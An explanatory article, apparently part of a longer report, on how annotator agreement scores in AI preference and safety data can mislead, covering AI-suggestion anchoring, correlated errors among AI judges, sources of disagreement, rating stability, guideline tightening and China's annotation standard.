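Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much an AI's suggestions increase agreement between people's labels. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. The main dataset had 200 quotes about health and vaccine decisions and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as text, as text that said they came from an AI, or as highlighted options on the form.

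The table gives the average share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose, for three standards of what counts as the crowd's choice:

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highest figure for all five annotators came from the highlighted options. Overlap stayed far from the unaided level even when annotators were told that the suggestions came from an AI. Suggestions also made people more confident in their answers. They did not make people faster, although the forms with suggestions included an extra question.

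These changes don't prove that the assisted labels were worse, because GPT-4 might have noticed themes that unaided crowdworkers overlooked. Results from a second model help test this possibility. The comparison uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and unnecessary labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its suggestions instead. But the two models scored only 0.62 against each other. Each crowd had moved towards the model whose suggestions it saw, even where the models differed, so the increases in F1 can't all have come from people noticing the right answer.

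A developer who looked only at the final labels could also draw the wrong conclusion about the conversations. The majority of unaided annotators identified four quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority identified 19 such quotes.

The researchers also hid test questions in the task, using ones that nearly everyone in an earlier group had answered the same way. Annotators failed 11.6% of these across all conditions, and the AI suggestions made no significant difference to the failure rate. The test questions could show whether people understood the task, but not whether they made up their own minds on the difficult quotes. Schroeder and colleagues warn that giving several annotators the same AI suggestions inherently raises their agreement, so researchers can treat that agreement as evidence of quality only if they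 have reason to trust the AI's judgement over people's. The participants were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and the researchers leave open whether specialists would resist the suggestions better.

### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Developers who replace people with a panel of AI judges also need to know whether the judges' errors are independent. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to test questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. More accurate judges may therefore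 be able to correct fewer of each other's mistakes.

The effect on a panel can be large. If k judges give scores whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces random variation as much as this number of independent judges would:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are equivalent to only two. The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate, and it covers only errors that vary from item to item, not a bias that all the judges share.

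Asking one model to play several experts probably does little to make its labels independent. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models label transcripts of tutoring sessions. In a preliminary test, agreement depended more on which model did the labelling than on which expert it was told to imitate. They therefore sensibly used six models from different companies, but the leaderboard results suggest that such models can still share many errors. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either did with the unaided crowd (0.47 and 0.44). Mistakes by the crowd could explain some of that gap, so it is weaker evidence of shared error than a comparison with known answers.

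### Which shared errors can the usual remedies detect?

Changing the order of the responses can expose a preference for whichever comes first, but the developer has to shuffle the order separately for each annotator. Suppose everyone picks the first response on 20% of pairs and is 95% accurate on the rest, as before. If all annotators see the same order, they agree on 92% of pairs. If each sees a random order, they agree on only half of the affected pairs, and total agreement falls to 82%. Separate shuffling turns the shared error into random disagreement, which an agreement score can detect and a majority vote can reduce. It doesn't remove biases toward length, tone or flattery, because these features stay with the response wherever it appears.

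Controlling for length can detect a preference for long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) tested this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. When one model was instructed to be more or less wordy, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After a statistical adjustment for length, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Similar adjustments can work for other features, such as headings or bullet points, but only if a developer thinks to measure them. If longer answers are more complete, the adjustment may also remove part of the quality that annotators were supposed to reward.

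Reference answers are better suited to errors of fact. An annotator with an atlas can reject a confident claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, and one with a correct account of a misconception is less likely to reward an answer that supports it. But because all the annotators share the reference, it can create a new shared error if it is wrong or omits an important point. Tallam warns of this in the Hindustan Times, describing five reviewers who follow the same incomplete rule and all reach the same wrong result. A reference written by an AI carries the same risk as an AI suggestion.

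Experts can find mistakes that other annotators lack the knowledge or time to notice, provided they work without seeing the existing labels or an AI's suggestions. Their findings depend heavily on which items the developer sends them. In a study by He and colleagues, experts labelled the transcript passages on which six AI models disagreed most and explained their reasoning. An AI then used the explanations to revise the labelling instructions. With the revised instructions, the models' pooled labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of a test set, compared with 57.8% using instructions that experts had spent six months developing. Disagreement helped find unclear instructions, but the disagreement score is zero whenever all six models give the same label, even if that label is wrong.

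In the opening example, the two annotators always agree on the misleading pairs, so an expert who reviewed only disagreements would never see those pairs. An expert who checked 200 randomly chosen pairs on which the annotators agreed would find about 44 wrong labels, as long as the tone did not mislead the expert too. Experts who trained together or rely on the same outdated textbook will still share some errors.

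Adding annotators from the same pool gives a more precise estimate of how often the pool agrees, but it can't show whether the pool is wrong. Annotators from a different pool might reveal a shared error if they aren't affected by the cue that caused it. For example, speakers of another dialect might not find the same tone authoritative. If the two groups disagree, the developer has a reason to investigate but doesn't yet know which group is right.

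## When annotators disagree, are they careless or do they hold different values?

Careless annotators and careful ones with different views can produce the same agreement score. Suppose opinion on every preference pair in a dataset splits 70 to 30, and nobody clicks the wrong button. Two annotators chosen at random agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), and kappa is 0.16 if the labels are balanced overall. Annotators who all hold the same opinions but click the wrong button on 30% of pairs would get the same figures.

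A developer could tell these groups apart by having everyone label the same pairs again a few weeks later. The people with different views would repeat all their choices, while those who click the wrong button would repeat only 58%.

### Five sources of disagreement

Annotators may disagree because they are careless or hold different values. The table also covers disagreements that arise because annotators read the instructions differently, the prompt has more than one meaning, or their tastes differ.

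| Source | Example | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator who knows the capital of Australia clicks the answer that names Sydney | The annotator chooses differently the next time, or accepts the correction at once |
| Unclear instructions | One annotator judges the whole conversation, another only the chatbot's reply | Each repeats their own labels, but the disagreement ends when the developer clarifies the task |
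| Ambiguous item | A user asks about Georgia, and one response covers the country and the other the US state | The disagreement ends when the prompt includes the missing detail |
| Taste | Two correct explanations differ only in length | Each annotator repeats the choice, favours the same style on unrelated topics and finds the other choice reasonable |
| Values | A mild joke about a religion or a polite refusal | Each annotator repeats the choice even after clarification, and defends it by what a chatbot ought to do |

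One observation is rarely enough to tell why annotators disagree. Someone who misread the instructions will repeat their labels as consistently as someone with firm values, so besides having annotators label the same items again, the developer has to change the instructions and see whether the disagreement goes away.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They arrived at a similar list of sources of disagreement: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. They argue that problems which look alike in the finished labels often need changes to different parts of the process. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) instead uses two categories, counting disagreement as noise if fixing mistakes or clarifying the task would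 generally resolve it, and as signal if it comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences.

Real disagreements can have several causes at once. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that people from different groups may systematically read the same ambiguous text in different ways. For example, a request for a "light" joke about a religion is ambiguous because annotators' ideas of "light" depend partly on how much respect they think religion deserves.

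Developers can also show annotators their disagreements and ask why they occurred. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, annotators sorted their own disagreements into errors, answers that could both be correct, and subjective differences. Before this review, they gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted that the other answer was based on a valid reading of the comment. A review like this is quick, but people may concede an error just to be agreeable.

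### What do people disagree about in preference data?

Taste seems to explain much of the disagreement in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, studied in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers put them back.

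Weighted kappa, with squared weights, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both count as "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. Zhang and colleagues classed a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes. Three of them then labelled the causes in another 50 pairs from each dataset. The shares add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

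| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
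| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described what such a server does, and the other began to act like one. In an example involving aesthetic taste, annotators chose between two recipes for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky".

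Disagreements about refusals come closest to disagreements about values. They were common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2, perhaps because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's data on harmlessness. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. Two annotators may disagree about a response with a wrong date because one of them missed it, or because both noticed it and differ over how much it matters.

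Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators. If one response is much longer than the other, a split between annotators will look like a disagreement about length even if half of them were guessing. The researchers' own agreement on the causes was moderate, with an alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Only the first meets Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667.

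### Do reward models and AI judges notice?

A reward model could reflect divided opinion by giving two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small score gaps identified the pairs of responses that strongly divided annotators, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than guessing. They included two large public models and smaller ones the researchers trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote.

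Training on every label should in principle narrow the gap on divided pairs, but only if the model can predict from the text alone which new pairs will divide people. It evidently did not learn to do this. Models designed to predict a spread of scores did somewhat better, reaching up to 0.65.

On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner about as often when annotators diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often when they diverged (57.3% against 64.6%), but not for the most divisive pairs (65.0%).

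When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For prompts that could be read in more than one way, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered more than one reading and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify.

Divisive prompts can distort a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. A developer whose policy is to refuse such requests would lose points on prompts that people disagree about. The researchers recommend removing these prompts from general tests of ability. The judges they used are about two years old, so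 newer ones may behave differently.

### Would annotators make the same choice again?

No annotator in Zhang and colleagues' analysis judged the same pair twice, so we can't tell from the data whether their preferences were stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the paper tested its models only on those marked "much better".

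A developer can use this figure to estimate how much of the disagreement between annotators is mere instability. Let s be the share of their own choices that annotators repeat. If there are two options and everyone departs from their settled view at random and equally often, the share of pairs on which two people's settled views match, t, is given by:

2t − 1 = (2p_o − 1) / (2s − 1)

Suppose annotators agree with each other on 64% of pairs. If they repeat 68% of their own choices when shown the same pairs again, their settled views match on about 89% of pairs, and most of the observed disagreement comes from annotators choosing inconsistently. If they repeat 90% of their own choices, their settled views match on only 67.5% of pairs, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in those views.

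Attentive annotators can still give unstable answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. When the responses were identical, they gave the maximum score 46 times out of 48, so they were clearly reading. But when they saw ordinary pairs again in reverse order after a long delay, they gave the same rating for overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases.

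Experts also change their minds. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to score some business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the rest moved by just one point. All the reported percentages are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that very few proposals were scored again. A one-point change also doesn't necessarily alter which of two proposals an expert prefers.

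### Are some choices too unstable to be preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should settle whether annotators are careless or hold different values before deciding how to combine their views. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer because someone had asked.

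Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude has no preference behind it, so it tells the developer nothing about values.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the occasion.
- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for example when the annotator misunderstands it.
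- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

They grant that a constructed preference can still be useful. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, even though their choices in two randomly drawn contexts would match only 62.5% of the time.

The researchers checked whether each person rated very similar items consistently in two datasets. People rated AI responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both out of 100. The same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 comparisons in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

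Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They based this distinction partly on content, treating inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes and inconsistent ratings of a controversial topic as constructed preferences, so it is unsurprising that non-attitudes clustered on trivial exchanges. A developer who wants to learn about people's values may lose little by discarding ratings of greetings.

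In PluriHarms, which covers questions that matter more, one person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a similar request at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two requests as equivalent, but the one rated 0 gave the goal as maximising power output, which may have sounded like ordinary engineering to someone without technical knowledge. Across all the pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

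Inconsistent annotators also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates every prompt at 100 can't be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can move in either direction. Filtering for consistency could therefore remove people with moderate views as well as people with no views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

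Consistency checks miss some problems. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may answer consistently while measuring different things.

Their argument is a good reason to repeat some items before treating disagreement as a difference in values. Every diverging pair in Zhang and colleagues' study had at least one annotator with a strong preference, and strong preferences appear to be more stable, so the argument weakens the study's findings less than it might seem to. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, and these pairs are the best candidates for genuine disagreement.

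### Psychiatrists with the same training and instructions

Experts may disagree for principled reasons even when they share a profession and a detailed rating guide. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) collected 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences, then independently rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm.

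The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.223 and 0.556. The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI. Krippendorff's alpha on this factor was −0.203, so two ratings of the same response differed more, on average, than two ratings picked at random from the whole set.

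One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a boundaries score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Expert A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In an interview afterwards, C explained that a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

This steady gap in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. C barely ranked the responses, so the negative alpha doesn't mean that C preferred the ones A disliked. If a developer turned C's boundaries scores into preference pairs, at least 85% of random pairs would be ties.

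The interviews also showed different approaches to the other factors. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B looked for empathy and practical next steps, because B thought a safe but cold response may drive a person away. C stressed that a response suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues argue that these are coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the three holds.

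The paper describes disagreement as highest for suicide and self-harm, but its figures show only that these were among the most divisive topics. The psychiatrists' scores lay 0.598 points from their shared average for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 points for self-harm, compared with 0.602 for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

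Jafari and colleagues present their results as an "existence proof". Three psychiatrists are enough to show that this kind of disagreement occurs, but too few to show how common it is. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so the study can't separate the effect of a clinical philosophy from one person's rating habits. All three trained in the United States, and each rated every response only once. The interviews came after the ratings, and Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed that people can justify a choice they never made.

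Jafari and colleagues report that C also saw the most potential harm, which would fit a strict outlook, because C gave the highest scores on the harm factors. But this evidence is hard to interpret, since they describe 5 as the best score on every factor in the rating guide, which would mean C saw the least harm.

The dispute over boundaries may also be a case of unclear instructions, since the guide could have stated whether a reminder was necessary. Such an instruction would have brought the scores together without settling whether an AI ought to give a reminder.

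### Can labels reveal an annotator's rules?

Expert C's boundaries scores resemble a pattern that developers often take as a sign of carelessness. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 people for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. Speed is good evidence that someone did not read the conversations, but identical labels are weaker evidence because someone with a strict or lenient standard can also give them.

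The 104 remaining ratings for each conversation made it possible to compare demographic groups. Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the DICES ratings to infer each annotator's rules without interviewing anyone. An AI model first marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a chatbot changing the subject. A simple program then learned which combinations of concepts led a given annotator to choose "unsafe". The researchers compared these rules with rules learned from a safety expert's labels.

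The method was checked on AI annotators whose rules were known. One was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the learned rules reflected this difference.

The method found several reasons why human annotators departed from the expert's labels. Some marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding that better training could fix. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The safety policy did not clearly cover these cases, so the suggested remedy is to clarify the policy.

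The researchers also found differences between groups, and they recommend deliberating about how to include several perspectives. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. These rules were learned from only 350 conversations, so some may rest on very few examples.

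The labels also can't show why someone follows a rule. An annotator who objects to a chatbot changing the subject may have interpreted the policy differently, or may believe that a chatbot has a duty to correct falsehoods. Oesterling and colleagues accept that ambiguity in a policy and differences in values are often hard to tell apart, because clarifying a policy usually means choosing between values.

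*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate the two kinds of disagreement automatically. Its statistical model removes noisy labels but keeps systematic disagreements between groups. On artificial data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining labels. A method like this depends on recording the right backgrounds. The three psychiatrists shared a profession and a country of training, so those two facts would not have predicted their disagreement about boundaries.

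### How the annotator pool sets the score

When people hold different views, a developer can change the agreement score just by recruiting different people. Suppose the same people are in the minority on every pair in the 70–30 example. The table shows how agreement changes with the mix of annotators:

| Share of the pool that holds the majority view | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
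| 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

All of these annotators are equally careful. A pool drawn only from the minority would also have a kappa of 1, but it would give every pair the opposite label.

Screening annotators by agreement can have the same effect as recruiting from one side. In the 70–30 pool, an annotator with the majority view agrees with a random colleague 70% of the time, and one with the minority view only 30% of the time. If the developer dismisses everyone whose agreement is below 50%, the minority disappears and the remaining annotators agree completely.

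*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, compared the crowdworkers and experts who labelled MultiPref, in which two annotators from each pool judged every pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other, the pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On a smaller dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and outside experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

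These reversals don't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Ignoring ties, suppose everyone held the same opinions and erred at random on 18% of pairs. Both annotators in a pool would sometimes make the same mistake, so when both pools were unanimous, they would pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Comparing two separate groups of experts would show how many reversals to expect by chance, but MultiPref has only two experts per pair. Across the whole dataset, those two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

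Jha's comparison with AI judges gives some evidence that crowdworkers and experts differ systematically. Three judges from two companies agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. This could mean the judges favor the same things as the crowdworkers, or that the experts' labels were less consistent. Jha proposed an explanation based on noise in the judges' labels, then withdrew it when the results did not fit.

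Despite the reversals, the ranking of the six models in MultiPref was the same whichever pool Jha used. Reversals in opposite directions partly cancel out when a developer averages them into a win rate, and changing the pool moved no model's win rate by more than 2.8 points. The unchanged ranking was also partly luck, since two models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that changing the pool would alter at least one position 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten spaced evenly over the same range.

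## How can a rulebook raise agreement by settling a contested question?

A developer can also raise agreement by telling the existing annotators which answer to give. If the guidelines rule out jokes about religion, an annotator who likes such a joke can still label it as the guidelines require, which raises agreement without changing anyone's opinion of the joke.

### Opinions and rulings

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators report what they believe, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the one belief spelled out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants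 a filter for its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
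| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Because the assignment was random, opinions in the prescriptive group probably varied as much as in the descriptive group. The prescriptive group's kappa of 0.78 therefore measures how well people followed the guidelines, and gives very little evidence of whether they found the posts hateful.

The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but its annotators agreed with each other no more than those in the descriptive group did. Annotators in both groups also disagreed among themselves about much the same posts, which suggests that annotators with only a short definition fall back on their own views. A developer who gives annotators a one-line definition of "harmful" may therefore mistake their personal opinions for applications of that definition. Röttger and colleagues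 call this an undesirable middle ground, because the labels neither show the range of opinion nor consistently reflect one policy.

When annotators apply a written rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that the rule has a gap, so Röttger and colleagues accept agreement as a useful but noisy measure of quality. They argue that when annotators give their own opinions instead, kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is. Descriptive annotation is also expensive when the aim is to represent a whole population, since each item may need dozens or hundreds of annotators. Röttger and colleagues cite one study that had 641 annotators but only 15 texts.

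### How developers tighten guidelines

Developers usually reach a high agreement score over several rounds. They draft categories, have annotators label a pilot sample, and measure agreement. Then they tighten the rules where annotators disagreed, retrain those who still don't follow them, remove those who don't improve, and measure again.

Suppose ten annotators compare mild jokes about religion with polite refusals. Seven always prefer the refusal and three always prefer the joke.

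1. The draft guidelines ask for "the more respectful response". The three annotators who prefer the joke think that treating religion as an ordinary subject for humour is respectful, so everyone follows their own view. Two annotators chosen at random agree 53% of the time, and kappa is 0.07.
2. The developer adds a rule that a chatbot should decline to joke about religion. Two of the three comply. Agreement rises to 80% and kappa to 0.60.
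3. The last annotator keeps choosing the joke after retraining, and the developer removes them. Agreement is now 100% and kappa is 1.

If the developer had instead told annotators to choose the joke unless it insults believers, the same cycle could have ended with a kappa of 1 and the opposite label on every pair. The final score therefore shows that annotators can apply the rule, but not whether the rule is right.

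Many revisions to a rulebook are harmless. Telling annotators to judge only the chatbot's reply, not the user's message, clears up a misunderstanding without taking sides in a dispute. But it raises kappa in the same way as a rule about religious jokes, so a reader who sees only the final score can't tell how much of the increase came from clearer instructions and how much from settling disputes.

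*BeaverTails* describes its own annotation cycle in unusual detail. Candidates had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test, and about 70 of roughly 200 were hired. The researchers then rejected every batch they received in the first two weeks, and the annotation company urgently asked for face-to-face meetings. The company collected annotators' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily. Looking back, the researchers thought the checklist of harms had helped annotators understand "our intentions". They chose not to demand 100% agreement, partly because that might add more of their own biases to the data.

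Annotators and researchers had disagreed about marijuana legalisation as well as gun control. The published guidelines tell annotators to treat strong subjective opinions on political questions as unsafe and to look for replies that present both sides. This is a reasonable policy for a chatbot, and annotators can apply it fairly consistently. It also settles the contested question of whether a chatbot does harm by arguing for legalisation. The guidelines exempt some moral issues as beyond dispute, such as whether Hitler was a bad person, so someone had to decide which questions have two sides.

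Another rule puts encouraging users to join demonstrations in the same list as arson and street shootings. An annotator who considers peaceful protest a civic right would have to mark such encouragement as unsafe or risk failing the quality check.

In the finished dataset, annotators agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, for a kappa of about 0.63. This agreement rate is almost exactly what one would expect if each annotator matched the researchers' standard 90% of the time and departed from it independently. Annotators agreed only 60.91% of the time on which of two responses was less harmful, and 62.39% of the time on which was more helpful. With balanced labels, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.22 and 0.25. The figures suggest that the checklist gave annotators a common way to decide whether a response broke a rule, but that deciding which of two responses was safer still depended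 heavily on personal judgement.

### Five researchers and a taxonomy of values

A high score is even easier to misread when the categories are abstract. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied which human values appear in the data developers use for RLHF. They searched nine journals in philosophy and science studies for papers on "human value" and sorted what they found into seven categories, such as "Information Seeking" and "Well-being & Peace".

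Five researchers practised with this taxonomy and discussed it over several rounds, then independently coded the same 200 preferences from Anthropic's dataset. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85. If the sample had the same mix of categories as the larger set they coded later, that alpha means two researchers chose the same category about 89% of the time.

Obi and colleagues conclude that several people can apply the labels consistently once they understand the taxonomy. The score supports this for the five people who did the labeling, but it is weaker evidence that strangers could do the same from the written definitions. The five had discussed the categories together, and Krippendorff warns that such discussion can raise a score without improving the instructions.

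The score also doesn't show that the taxonomy divides human values correctly. In the full set of 6,501 preferences, the researchers assigned 37% to Information Seeking, 31% to Wisdom/Knowledge and only 3% to Justice, Human & Animal Rights. These shares depend on counting information seeking as a value and on giving each preference exactly one label. Another team that treated a question about train times as a task with no particular value behind it, or allowed several values per conversation, could reach the same alpha and report very different shares for Anthropic's data.

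Obi and colleagues then trained an automatic classifier on their labels and ran it on three whole datasets. When they checked 500 of its results, it had chosen the correct value 84% of the time, as judged by the same seven categories.

### China's annotation standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) is a national standard for data annotation that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, numbered GB/T 45674-2025, is recommended, not mandatory. It covers preference data, which it defines as scores or rankings that annotators give to different responses to the same prompt.

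The standard sets no minimum kappa, alpha or other agreement coefficient. The organisation running the annotation must include quality indicators in its rules, but it can choose which ones. When annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes and records the final decision. If the arbitrator doesn't approve a label, the organisation discards the item or sends it back for relabelling. Every safety item needs approval from at least one reviewer, and nobody may both label and review within the same task. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail verification, the whole batch is void.

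These rules test how many items fail verification, not how often annotators agree. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 safety items and disagree on 300. The arbitrator settles the 300, a reviewer approves everything, and verification finds 20 faulty items. The batch passes with a failure rate of 2%, although the annotators agreed on only 70% of the items. If they had agreed on all 1,000 items but 60 had failed verification, the batch would have been void.

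The procedure handles shared errors better than an agreement threshold, because a reviewer can reject a label that every annotator chose. But the reviewer and the arbitrator apply the same rules as the annotators, so they can't catch an error in the rules. They also examine finished labels, and people who see a suggested label tend to move towards it, as Schroeder and colleagues found with suggestions from AI models. A 95% approval rate may therefore be easier to reach than 95% agreement between people who label independently.

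The organisation must also log corrections, including the original label, the new one and who assigned each. An auditor could use these records to reconstruct some of the disputes, but the final labels used to train a model would not record them.

Most of the contested values come from a companion standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. Its appendix lists 31 risks, and GB/T 45674 requires safety data to cover the main ones, recommending at least 200 items for each. The list has five parts:

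- Eight risks concern content that violates "socialist core values". They include promoting terrorism, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining social stability.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example on the basis of ethnicity, gender or belief.
- Five concern commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation.
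- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful content in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

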